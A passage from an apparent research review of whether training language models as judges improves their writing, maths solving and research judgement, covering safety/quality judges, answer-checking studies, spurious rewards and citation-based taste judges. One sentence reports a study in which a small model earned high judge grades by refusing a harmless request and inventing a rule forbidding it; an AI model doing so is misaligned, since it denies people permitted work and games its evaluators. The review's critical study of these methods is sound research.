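However, the model trained with this judge for safety and quality scored 38.0 on factuality, below both the starting model and ordinary training on the same text, even though the judge had learned to detect factual errors in the corrupted text. Part of the reason may be the judge's prompt, which tells it to put coherence first and consider facts only when both continuations are coherent. A small model's continuations probably differ more in coherence than in accuracy. The researchers did not publish a factuality score for the model trained with this judge for quality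 alone.

The rise in safety from 76.9 to 91.1 is also weak evidence about the effect of training the judge on corrupted text, because the judge learned from the 70B model's labels to recognise unsafe passages. The gain was smallest on XSTest, which tests whether a model can tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Acceptable responses to its unsafe requests rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%.

### Separating the judge from the rewritten text

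A model might improve because it was trained on better text rather than because a judge chose well. In the safety experiments, the improved text came from a rewriter, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to leave safe continuations unchanged and make unsafe ones safe. The following runs, all on RedPajama, separate the two effects fairly well.

| Text used in each update | How the better text was picked | Quality, ordinary contexts | Quality, unsafe contexts | Safety |
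|---|---|---|---|---|
| True continuation, imitated | – | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Rewritten continuation, imitated | – | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Rewrite and one by the model, DPO | Always the rewrite | 53.6 | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| Rewrite and one by the model, DPO | By the judge | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
| 16 by the model, DPO | By the judge | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| 16 by the model and the true one, DPO | By the judge | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

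Imitating the rewrites made the model safer but did not improve its writing. Comparing the third and fourth rows best isolates the judge's effect, because both use the same kinds of text and the same loss. Letting the judge choose, instead of always preferring the rewrite, raised quality by 6.6 points on ordinary contexts and 4.1 on unsafe ones, so most of the gain on unsafe contexts did not depend on the judge.

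When the candidates were only 16 continuations by the model, quality on ordinary contexts still reached 71.1, so exposure to better writing cannot explain the improvement. When the true continuation competed with a single attempt by the model, quality was only 55.7. Having more candidates widens the gap between the best and worst continuations available to the judge, and so the quality gap within the pair.

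In the runs from random weights, most of the safety gain also came from imitating rewrites, and most of the quality gain came from the judge's choices. Ordinary pretraining gave a safety score of 85.2 and imitating rewrites gave 96.7, while letting the judge choose between a rewrite and the model's own text added less than a point. For writing quality on ordinary contexts, imitating rewrites raised the win rate against the existing 1.4B Llama only from 1.3% to 1.6%, and the judge's choices raised it to 32.4%.

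The separation is not perfect, because the judge also helped train the rewriter by scoring its versions of unsafe passages, so rewritten text carries some of the judge's influence. The experiments also lack a control in which DPO trains on the same continuations with random labels. In one run, the model imitated one of its own continuations each time with no selection, and its output collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols that scored 99.5 for safety and 2.0 for quality. Imitation therefore needs some form of selection, but this run does not show what DPO would do with random choices.

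### Who graded the outputs

In the tests, gpt-oss-120b graded writing quality, safety and most of the factuality tasks. For writing quality, it used the same prompt as in training. Where gpt-oss-120b had also been the training judge, the model was trained to score well with the same judge that later graded it. The runs with the 8B judge are a cleaner test because a different model graded the results.

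This also makes the comparison between the two judges unfair. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges are clearly biased towards their own student models. On the standard tests, which need no grader, gpt-oss-120b led the 8B judge by 51.1 to 49.6, so it was probably the better teacher, but its 12-point lead in writing quality may exaggerate the difference. The gain in factuality has some independent support from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, where training for factuality raised the stricter of two scores from 22.4 to 27.7.

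A high grade from gpt-oss-120b can also be misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a small model could earn a high grade by refusing a harmless request and inventing a rule that forbade it.

Much of the measured improvement in writing may be less repetition. In the tests, the models always produced the most probable next token, which often makes small pretrained models get stuck in loops. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b picked the continuation with less repetition. The model trained for quality by the 8B judge won 72.7% of those comparisons, close to its 72.1% for overall quality. The best model trained by gpt-oss-120b won 87.9% for less repetition and 86.3% for overall quality. Avoiding loops is an improvement, but it requires much less than a general sense of good writing. Human ratings of the trained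 models' continuations would help settle how much else improved, but Tan and colleagues don't report any.

### Transfer through a training signal

Learning to judge could lead to better writing in two ways. A model that has learned to judge text could select the texts another model learns from (transfer through a training signal), or it could become better at other tasks itself (transfer inside one model).

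The experiments so far test the judge's verdicts as a training signal for the writer. The two models have separate parameters, and the judge stays fixed while the writer trains. The writer learns only from the effect of the judge's choices and never receives its reasoning. The writer's progress is evidence that the verdicts contained useful information, but the judge may write no better than it did before its own training. Testing that would require comparing continuations by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from before and after its training as a judge, and the researchers do not report this comparison.

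*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy on data similar to its training data does not by itself predict how well it trains another model. Some judges taken from partway through their training were better for training other models than the finished versions.

Tan and colleagues argue that the writer did not just absorb the abilities of a larger model, because after training for safety and quality it beat the pretrained Llama-3.1 8B, which scored 66.1 for quality and 71.0 for safety. But the judge came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which had already learned from human preferences, so that version would have been the better comparison.

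A later version of the paper tests transfer inside one model. The 1.4B model writes a continuation and then a short assessment of whether the continuation is safe. Online DPO trains the continuation as before, while an added SFT term teaches the model to imitate the 8B judge's reasoning and verdict. Because the assessment comes after the continuation, it can affect the continuation only through training.

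The model's continuations were safe 94.6% of the time, which the researchers compare with 91.1% for the original method. An appendix gives 92.7% for the original method when it uses the same number of continuations, which would reduce the gain to 1.9 points. Writing quality fell slightly, from 73.6 to 71.3 on ordinary contexts.

A more direct control casts doubt on the explanation. In smaller runs with four continuations per context, the researchers removed the SFT term for verdicts and tested the model on XSTest's unsafe requests. Its responses were safe 50.0% of the time with the term and 52.0% without it, so learning to imitate verdicts had not made them safer. The term did make the model much better at recognising safe responses. When the model chose the best of eight responses by its own assessments, its choice was safe 73.5% of the time with the term and 47.5% without it.

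Larger runs are more favourable to the self-judging model. With eight continuations per context, it gave safe responses to 66.1% of the same requests, against 56.4% for the original method. However, it also trained only on its own continuations and received more verdicts on each, so the difference may not come from learning to judge. Repeating this run without the SFT term would test that directly.

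## Whether learning to check answers improves solving

If judgement carries over to other abilities, a model trained only to judge should get better at something else. Two studies from early 2026 tested this in mathematics by training models to decide whether a proposed solution was right, then giving them new problems to solve.

Both studies used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the method Tan and colleagues used to train their judge, rather than DPO. The labels are also automatic, because a program compares each solution's final answer with the known one. This has the advantage that no judge's taste affects the scores. But correctness is much narrower than text quality, and the program will label a solution right even if it reaches the right number through a faulty argument. These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether recognising good prose helps a model write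 it.

### Rewards within a group

One study used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and the other a close variant called DAPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and response $j$ earns a reward $r_j$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then turns the reward into an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

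The same training rule can teach a model to solve problems or to check solutions. For solving, the prompt is a problem, and the model is rewarded for the right final answer. For checking, the prompt also includes a proposed solution, and the model is rewarded for the right verdict on it. A group of verdicts on one solution works much like a set of verdict pairs, because training favours the right verdicts, and the reasoning that led to them, over the wrong ones.

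### Training only to check

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy only to solve problems and the other only to check its own solutions, for 1,000 steps each.

At each step of training the model to check answers, the researchers had it write several solutions to each problem in a batch. They threw out malformed and overlong solutions, along with every problem the model had not solved in any attempt. They then had the model judge equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest, spread over many problems. Without this balance, a model could earn rewards by always giving the more common verdict.

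This table shows how well the models solved problems afterwards, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Although the models trained to check answers never received a reward for solving problems, they solved about as many as the models trained to solve them. The 7B model did so with about a quarter of the tokens.

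### The missing starting scores

Transfer would show up as an improvement over the untrained models, but Chen, Wang and colleagues do not report those models' scores on these six tests. Four other studies tested the untrained 7B model on some of them: *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), *ScaleDiff* (2025) and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025).

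| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Untrained, in other studies | Trained to check | Trained to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.7–78.6 | 74.7 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0–12.9 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 18.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.6 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.8 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Minerva | 35.9 | 25.2 | 25.3 |

Training models to check answers seems to have helped on AIME 2024, AMC and OlympiadBench, but there is no sign of improvement on MATH-500 or AIME 2025. The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so the gain on AIME 2024 is two or three problems. Both trained models scored about ten points below the untrained one on Minerva, probably because the studies marked answers differently, so comparisons across studies are rough.

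The published scores still cast doubt on the run used as the standard for comparison. After 1,000 steps of training to solve problems, the 7B model scored 70.9 on MATH-500, below all four published scores for the untrained model, so matching this run is less impressive than matching a successful one.

Liu, Liang and colleagues report scores for the untrained smaller models on five of the six tests, averaging 15.5 for the 1.5B model and 29.8 for the 3B model. The versions trained to check answers averaged 25.7 and 34.1 on the same five. But Liu, Liang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, while the other study used 0.6. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random, and small models often make more mistakes at high temperatures.

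Chen, Wang and colleagues report one comparison with the untrained 1.5B model under their own settings. Each version answered every question 32 times and was scored on its most common answer.

| 1.5B model, most common of 32 answers | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
| Minerva | 14.3 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
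| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Training the model to check answers raised three of the four scores by 2 to 3 points. The trained model's single answers were already right 54.6% of the time on MATH-500, and voting added almost nothing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving its usual answer more consistently, and less from being able to solve more problems.

### Whether learning to solve improves checking

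The researchers also measured the reverse effect. They had each model judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Accuracy at checking | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve problems barely improved the 1.5B model's checking and made the 3B model's worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, in which learning to check improves solving but learning to solve does not improve checking. The 7B model is an exception. Training to solve raised its checking score by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to check. A larger model may be good enough at mathematics to check a solution by working out the answer itself. The results cover only three sizes from one model family, so it is hard to know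 whether the asymmetry disappears in larger models.

Liu, Liang and colleagues took pretrained Qwen 2.5 models of the same three sizes and trained them to solve problems and check solutions at the same time. In each training step, the model solved 1,024 problems and then judged 128 of its own solutions. Compared with training only to solve, this raised average solving accuracy from 24.0 to 24.4 for the 1.5B model, from 32.5 to 33.5 for the 3B model and from 41.7 to 42.9 for the 7B model.

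Checking accuracy rose much more, from 26.8% to 74.5% for the smallest model, but that figure is misleading. The model solved only 24.4% of the problems, so rejecting every solution would have been correct about 76% of the time. The larger models did better than that baseline. The 7B model solved 42.9% of the problems and checked with 69.2% accuracy, compared with about 57% for rejecting everything.

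The small gains in solving also didn't depend on how well the models checked. In another run, the researchers trained the model to judge a fixed set of solutions from an earlier model instead of its own latest ones. Its checking became much less accurate, but it solved problems about as well. If better checking had caused the gains in solving, those gains should have shrunk too.

### Judging first, then solving

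In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) used judging as preparation for ordinary training. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and used SFT to teach it to write long reasoning. It then went through two stages:

1. **Judging, for 145 steps.** The model read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about whether the solution was right, and gave a verdict of 1 or 0. It saw only the cleaned-up solution, without the long reasoning behind it. The solutions came from the model itself and from a smaller one, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem.
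2. **Solving, for 105 steps.** The same model then solved problems and received a reward for each right answer.

The main comparison was with 250 steps of training on solving alone. The researchers also tested training on judging alone, and a version whose first stage mixed judging and solving equally. Five of the ten tests covered mathematics, and the other five covered science, following instructions, coding, general knowledge and logic puzzles. The reinforcement learning had not included any of those last five subjects.

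| Training after SFT | Mathematics | Other subjects | Tokens, mathematics | Tokens, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.5 | 22,600 | 9,100 |
| Solving only | 76.1 | 73.7 | 23,400 | 9,800 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 77.8 | 22,400 | 8,500 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 78.1 | 14,800 | 9,100 |
| Mixed, then solving | 79.7 | 75.0 | 16,400 | 12,400 |

Duo and colleagues conclude that better judging "does not reliably translate into better generation", because the full two-stage method scored 3.9 points higher in mathematics than training on judging alone. That comparison shows that the second stage helps, not that judging fails to transfer. Training on judging alone raised the starting model's score on nine of the ten tests. The exception was MATH-500, where the score fell from 97.4 to 97.2.

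The researchers also write that training on judging alone made answers substantially longer, but this is true only in comparison with the two-stage model. In mathematics, the answers were almost exactly as long as the starting model's.

The most surprising result is that training on verdicts about mathematical solutions also improved scores outside mathematics. The score for following instructions rose from 80.6 to 85.9, for coding from 57.4 to 61.4 and for science from 63.0 to 66.9. Training on judging alone raised the average outside mathematics by 3.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the full method. Training on solving alone lowered that average by 0.8 points, although it used the same problems and, if judging alone stopped at the end of the first stage, many more steps. Further training in general therefore cannot explain the gain.

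Among the studies covered so far, this is the best evidence that learned judgement transfers to unrelated tasks, but it comes from one run on one model. The earlier SFT may have weakened some abilities, such as following instructions, by training the model to respond to everything with long reasoning. Practice with a different kind of prompt could have restored those abilities regardless of the verdict labels. A run with random labels would test this, but Duo and colleagues did not report one.

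Learning to judge also seems to have made the later training on solving more effective. In mathematics, 105 steps of solving training added 3.9 points after the judging stage, while 250 steps from the starting model added 2.1. The version that mixed judging and solving did equally well in mathematics, so the order matters little there, but that version lost most of the benefit in other subjects.

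Chen, Wang and colleagues trained their smaller models in the same order, with 400 steps of checking and then 600 of solving, and found less benefit.

| Average accuracy on six mathematics tests | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Checking, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

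For the two smaller models, adding a solving stage after checking did not improve on checking alone. Alternating between the two tasks gave the best results for the 1.5B and 7B models, by 1 to 2 points. The two studies differ in model size, how much the models reason before answering, and where the solutions came from. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain in *JudgeRLVR*.

### Qwen models and uninformative rewards

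All three reinforcement learning studies used only Qwen models, which can improve at mathematics for reasons unrelated to what is rewarded. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4 to 78.5, a gain of 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers.

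Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model could already do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6%.

The researchers trace the effect of random rewards to a cap in GRPO, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability relative to its previous value. With a cap of 20%, a token at 0.1 stops gaining at 0.12. The limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the cap never limits its gains. Random rewards push every token up about as often as down, and without the cap the pushes would cancel out on average. The cap blocks more of the upward pushes on unlikely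 tokens, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the cap, random rewards no longer brought a reliable gain.

The low starting score also makes the gain from training look larger than it is. When Shao and colleagues added meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt, the untrained model's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4 to 68.8, close to the 70.8 it reached after training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that the gains reported in several reinforcement learning papers look large partly because the starting scores are too low.

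Memorised test questions may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes gains from uninformative rewards to benchmark problems in Qwen's pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how such training can activate memorised answers. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) finds that such rewards can help even without this contamination. AIME 2025 helps to separate memorisation from other causes because its problems appeared after the Qwen 2.5 models. Shao and colleagues found that correct labels had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The 7B model trained to check was also furthest behind the one trained to solve on this test, and did no better than the untrained model.

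The objection applies less directly to the checking studies than it first appears to. Shao and colleagues saw their large gains in models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Chen, Wang and colleagues used, barely improved with any reward, even correct ones, in tests of about 100 steps. But the checking run lasted ten times as long, and those tests did not include the smaller instruction-tuned models. Chen, Wang and colleagues also loosened the cap on upward changes, which should weaken the bias without removing it.

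*JudgeRLVR* includes a run trained only on solving, which partly answers this objection. If any reward were enough to improve this model, training on solving should have helped as much as training on judging. In mathematics it did, with gains of 2.1 and 1.9 points, so the objection could explain that result. It is harder to explain the results outside mathematics this way, because judging raised the average there while solving lowered it.

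The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and adding control runs with uninformative rewards. When a model is trained to check answers, such a control would reward its verdicts at random on the same solutions. None of the three checking studies reports a control run of this kind.

### Practice at solving hidden inside checking

Training a model to check answers may also give it a good deal of practice at solving problems. A model that reasons before giving its verdict can solve the problem itself and accept the proposed solution if the two answers match.

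Suppose a model that works this way solves a problem correctly 40% of the time. If the proposed solution is right, the model's verdict is right only when its own answer is right, so the reward strengthens correct solving exactly as ordinary training would. If the proposed solution is wrong, the model will reject it after reaching almost any other answer, right or wrong, so the reward does little to train solving. When half of the proposed solutions are right, about half of the checking examples therefore train the model in the same way as ordinary problems. Any improvement in solving would then come from this extra practice, not from a transfer of judgement.

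Chen, Ma and colleagues ruled out this route by training the model to judge solutions without reasoning first. They used supervised fine-tuning on about 340,000 problems with proposed solutions. The model had to respond immediately with one of two fixed sentences, saying either that every step was correct or that there might be mistakes. The loss covered only this verdict, so the model did not learn to imitate the solutions either.

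This training still improved solving a little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 78.6 to 80.2 on MATH-500 and from 91.8 to 92.4 on GSM8K. Two Qwen models specialised in mathematics gained 2.6 and 3.2 points on MATH-500. The next table shows results for models that reason at length, averaged over MATH-500 and both AIME tests.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
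|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3 | 64.0 | 10,407 | 7,264 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2 | 74.3 | 9,554 | 6,327 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 10,928 | 8,265 |

Hidden practice therefore can't explain every gain from learning to check. It may still explain much of the gain in the reinforcement learning studies, where the models did reason before giving a verdict.

*VeriThinker* also includes label controls that the other studies lack. Chen, Ma and colleagues retrained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the two verdict sentences swapped, so that it approved wrong solutions and rejected right ones. Another version used the neutral words "North" and "South" as verdicts. Both versions shortened the model's reasoning on MATH-500 about as much as true labels did, with the same or slightly higher accuracy, but random labels did not shorten it.

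The model therefore benefited from learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones, regardless of which label it used for each. Stronger internal representations would produce this pattern. Pokharel and Agrawal proposed that explanation for MTQ-Eval but did not test it. But the controls show the effect on length more clearly than on accuracy, where the differences were small and came from a single test.

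### Error detection, length and style

A model that has learned to recognise mistakes might notice its own while solving a problem. To test this, Chen, Wang and colleagues collected the untrained 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include errors. They asked each model to continue from these flawed steps. The model trained to check reached the right answer significantly more often than both the untrained model and the model trained to solve. The model trained to solve did only slightly better than the untrained one.

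This is direct evidence that checking helps during solving, and the comparison includes the untrained model. However, the errors were artificial, and half of the solutions the model was trained on were wrong, so it may just have learned to distrust any reasoning in its prompt.

Chen, Ma and colleagues measured how training on verdicts affects when a model reconsiders its reasoning. Models trained to reason at length often write "Wait" before doing so. The researchers took 50 correct solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cut each one off just before the first "Wait", and measured the probability of that word. Training on verdicts lowered it. When they inserted a mistake, such as changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 3 × 7 = 27, the trained model's probability of writing "Wait" was about 1% higher than the original model's. A model trained by SFT to imitate short reasoning became less likely to write "Wait" with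 or without the mistake. Training on verdicts therefore made the model more selective about when to reconsider, though the increase after a mistake was very small.

Shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the cause of better solving. *VeriThinker* tested two other ways to shorten the 7B reasoning model's output, and both saved about as many tokens as training on verdicts. However, cutting off the output early lowered the model's average accuracy from 62.3 to 54.0, and training it to imitate short reasoning lowered it to 57.5.

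In the reinforcement learning studies, learning to check did not shorten answers much. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used 635 tokens per answer on MATH-500 before further training, 783 after training to check and 2,437 after training to solve. The reported three-quarters reduction arose mainly because training to solve made answers longer. In *JudgeRLVR*, answers became much shorter only in the second stage, when the model that had learned to judge was then trained to solve problems.

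Duo and colleagues attribute part of their result to a change of style. During the judging stage, the trained model's text became increasingly improbable under the starting model, while text from the run that trained only on solving remained probable. In the second stage, words that signal a change of mind, such as "but" and "wait", became rarer. These measurements show that the model's style changed, but not that the new style made it more accurate, since learning to detect errors could have changed both its style and its accuracy.

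### Other model families

The evidence from outside the Qwen family is limited. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only Llama model in these experiments. Training it on verdicts shortened its reasoning by a quarter, so the saving in tokens carried over from the Qwen models, but most of the accuracy gain did not. Its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points overall, with a 2.3-point gain on AIME 2024 and slightly lower scores on the other two tests.

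Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, found a larger gain with a different method. They used SFT to train models to imitate GPT-4o's critiques of answers to 50,000 questions, a little over half of which were answered correctly. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a pretrained model from a developer unrelated to Qwen's, improved from 20.3 to 27.5 on average over six mathematics tests. SFT on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions raised it only to 24.0, so exposure to a stronger model's writing does not explain the whole gain.

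But a critique also explains where a solution goes wrong and often how to fix it, so it teaches mathematics as well as checking. The researchers also used MATH-500 to choose the best checkpoint, and the critique-trained model led by 10.5 points on the closely related MATH test but by only 0 to 3.6 points on the other five tests.

The same method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.3 points and DeepSeek-Math-7B's by 7.2. The DeepSeek-Math gain is probably the better guide to what learning to critique can add, because Shao and colleagues had found that training the same Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by more than 19.3 points.

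## Learning research judgement from citation counts

The judges described so far learned from labels with a fairly clear basis, such as a known answer or a deliberately added error. Research ideas have no such label, and experts often disagree about which ones are worth pursuing. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, took their labels from citations, which researchers produce in the course of their own work. They trained a judge to predict which of two papers had more citations, then used its predictions to train a separate model to propose ideas.

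### Making pairs from published papers

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers from 2024 or earlier on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post their work. They paired papers from the same subcategory, such as computer vision or fluid dynamics, and about the same time, and marked the more-cited paper in each pair as better. Without this pairing, a model could do well just by preferring older papers and those from busier fields.

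The more-cited paper also had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. Papers with 30 and 20 citations qualify, because the gap of 10 is a third of the higher count. Papers with 100 and 80 do not, because the gap is only a fifth of the higher count, and neither do papers with 10 and 3, because the gap is only 7 citations. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

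The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which has the higher citation count. The judge is never asked which paper is better. Training used GRPO, described in the previous section, with eight responses per pair and a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The judge only compares abstracts, so it gets no practice in writing them.

### Verdicts that survive a change of order

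The judge scores a point only if it picks the right paper in both orders, as in the tests by Singh and colleagues, so random guessing scores 25. A model that always picks the first paper scores 0, although it would be right half the time in a single order. A model that has no research judgement but picks the same paper in both orders, for instance by always choosing the longer title, scores about 50.

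| Model | Untrained | Trained as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 28.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.2 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 58.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.7 | 82.7 |

The untrained 1.5B model's score of 5.3 is far below random guessing. A model that picked the same position about 94% of the time, regardless of what the papers contained, would get about the same score. Some of its answers may also have been unreadable, since it scored only 6.4% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%.

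Training raised the smaller model's score by 56.6 points, but as many as 45 of those could come from learning to give the same verdict whichever order a pair was shown in. That consistency is useful in a judge, but it doesn't show knowledge of research. Larger models were more consistent before training, so their gains are better evidence of improved judgement, though some of those gains may also come from consistency. The untrained 30B model missed 30.3% of pairs, meaning it was wrong in at least one order. If it was right in one of the two orders on half of these, its accuracy with each order scored separately was already about 77%, and part of its 13-point gain also came from consistency.

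### Later papers, other measures and other fields

The next table shows the 30B judge's scores on several kinds of test, all under the order-swap rule.

| Test | Pairs | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers, all fields | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Papers from September to December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
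| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Biology papers | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Held-out papers, judge trained on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7 | 76.4 |

On the main test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 without special training. The 1.1-point difference between it and the trained judge is too small to rank the two models on 1,000 pairs. The trained judge scored higher in mathematics and physics, while GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science, 87.5 to 83.5.

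A model might remember from its pretraining data that a famous paper was influential. The 2025 papers help to rule this out, especially those from September onwards, which appeared after Qwen3 was released. The judge gained almost 12 points on these too. However, Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, so this test measures early attention, not the long-term impact in their definition of scientific taste.

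The conference test is fairly easy because it leaves out close calls. Its pairs come from submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and the researchers kept only papers in the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. They also dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed widely. The median rating gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, a theoretical paper on graph neural networks with an average rating of 10 is matched with a paper on Amharic sentiment words with a rating of 0. A high score on such pairs is weak evidence of skill at judging borderline papers, which editors find difficult. The citation tests also leave out close calls, with a minimum gap of 50% and, for most fields, 32 citations.

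Altmetric scores measured online attention by counting mentions in news, social media, policy documents and similar sources. Papers probably attract mentions and citations for some of the same reasons, so this test is only partly independent of the training labels.

Training on computer science alone raised the 30B judge's scores by 3.4 points in mathematics, 6.5 in physics and 7.2 in the remaining fields. Training on all fields raised them by 9.8, 16.8 and 13.5, so roughly a third to a half of the benefit transferred from computer science to other fields. That may be an underestimate, because the computer science set was about a tenth the size of the full set. For the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models, training on computer science alone worked as well overall as training on all fields. Much of what those two models learned must therefore apply to any field, whether it is a sense of what makes work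 influential or just more consistent judgement.

The biology papers came from bioRxiv, an archive that the training data did not include. The gain on these papers was nine pairs out of 160, which could be due to chance.

### Controls for author, institution and topic

The judge doesn't see authors' names, but it might infer from an abstract that a well-known group wrote it. To test this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subcategory and quarter. To build another 245 pairs with closely related topics, they used a model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers and compared the lists.

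On both sets, the 4B and 30B Qwen3 judges beat their untrained versions by 8.3 to 11.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on differences in how famous the laboratory is or how fashionable the subject is. But papers by the same professor can still have different co-authors, and papers on similar topics can differ in how fashionable their methods are.

### What citations measure besides quality

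Some of the judge's published reasoning relies on the cues that these controls try to remove. In one pair, it chose Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on extracting structured information from text, citing the "brand power" of the Gemini name. In another, it preferred a report on a language model with strong benchmark results to a formally verified method for learning trajectories, which it considered rigorous but niche. The judge correctly picked the more cited paper both times, but this doesn't show which paper was better research.

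Researchers also cite a paper because they use its software, data or measurements. Tong and colleagues use a correct verdict on a 3D vision library to illustrate the rule of thumb that widely used tools collect more citations than papers about a single task. A useful tool is a real contribution, but its citation count measures how many people need it. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first.

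In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticise the pairs for comparing papers that pursue different goals. They think this makes the judge sensitive to surface cues, such as the topic's popularity or the way an abstract phrases its results. They trained their own reward model on descriptions that separated a paper's goal from its idea and left out its results. It sorted ideas into five levels of citations per year with 48.0% accuracy, against 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. Removing the results should make the judgement depend more on the idea, but they did not adjust their labels for subfield, so a topic's popularity still affects the labels.

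Citations and journal rank are also different measures. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers on seven dimensions and tests how well six of them predict the seventh. The other six explained 74% of the variation in citation impact but only 17% of the variation in journal impact, even with citation impact among the predictors. A judge trained on citations may therefore learn something quite different from one trained on where papers appeared.

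### Journal rank in the social sciences

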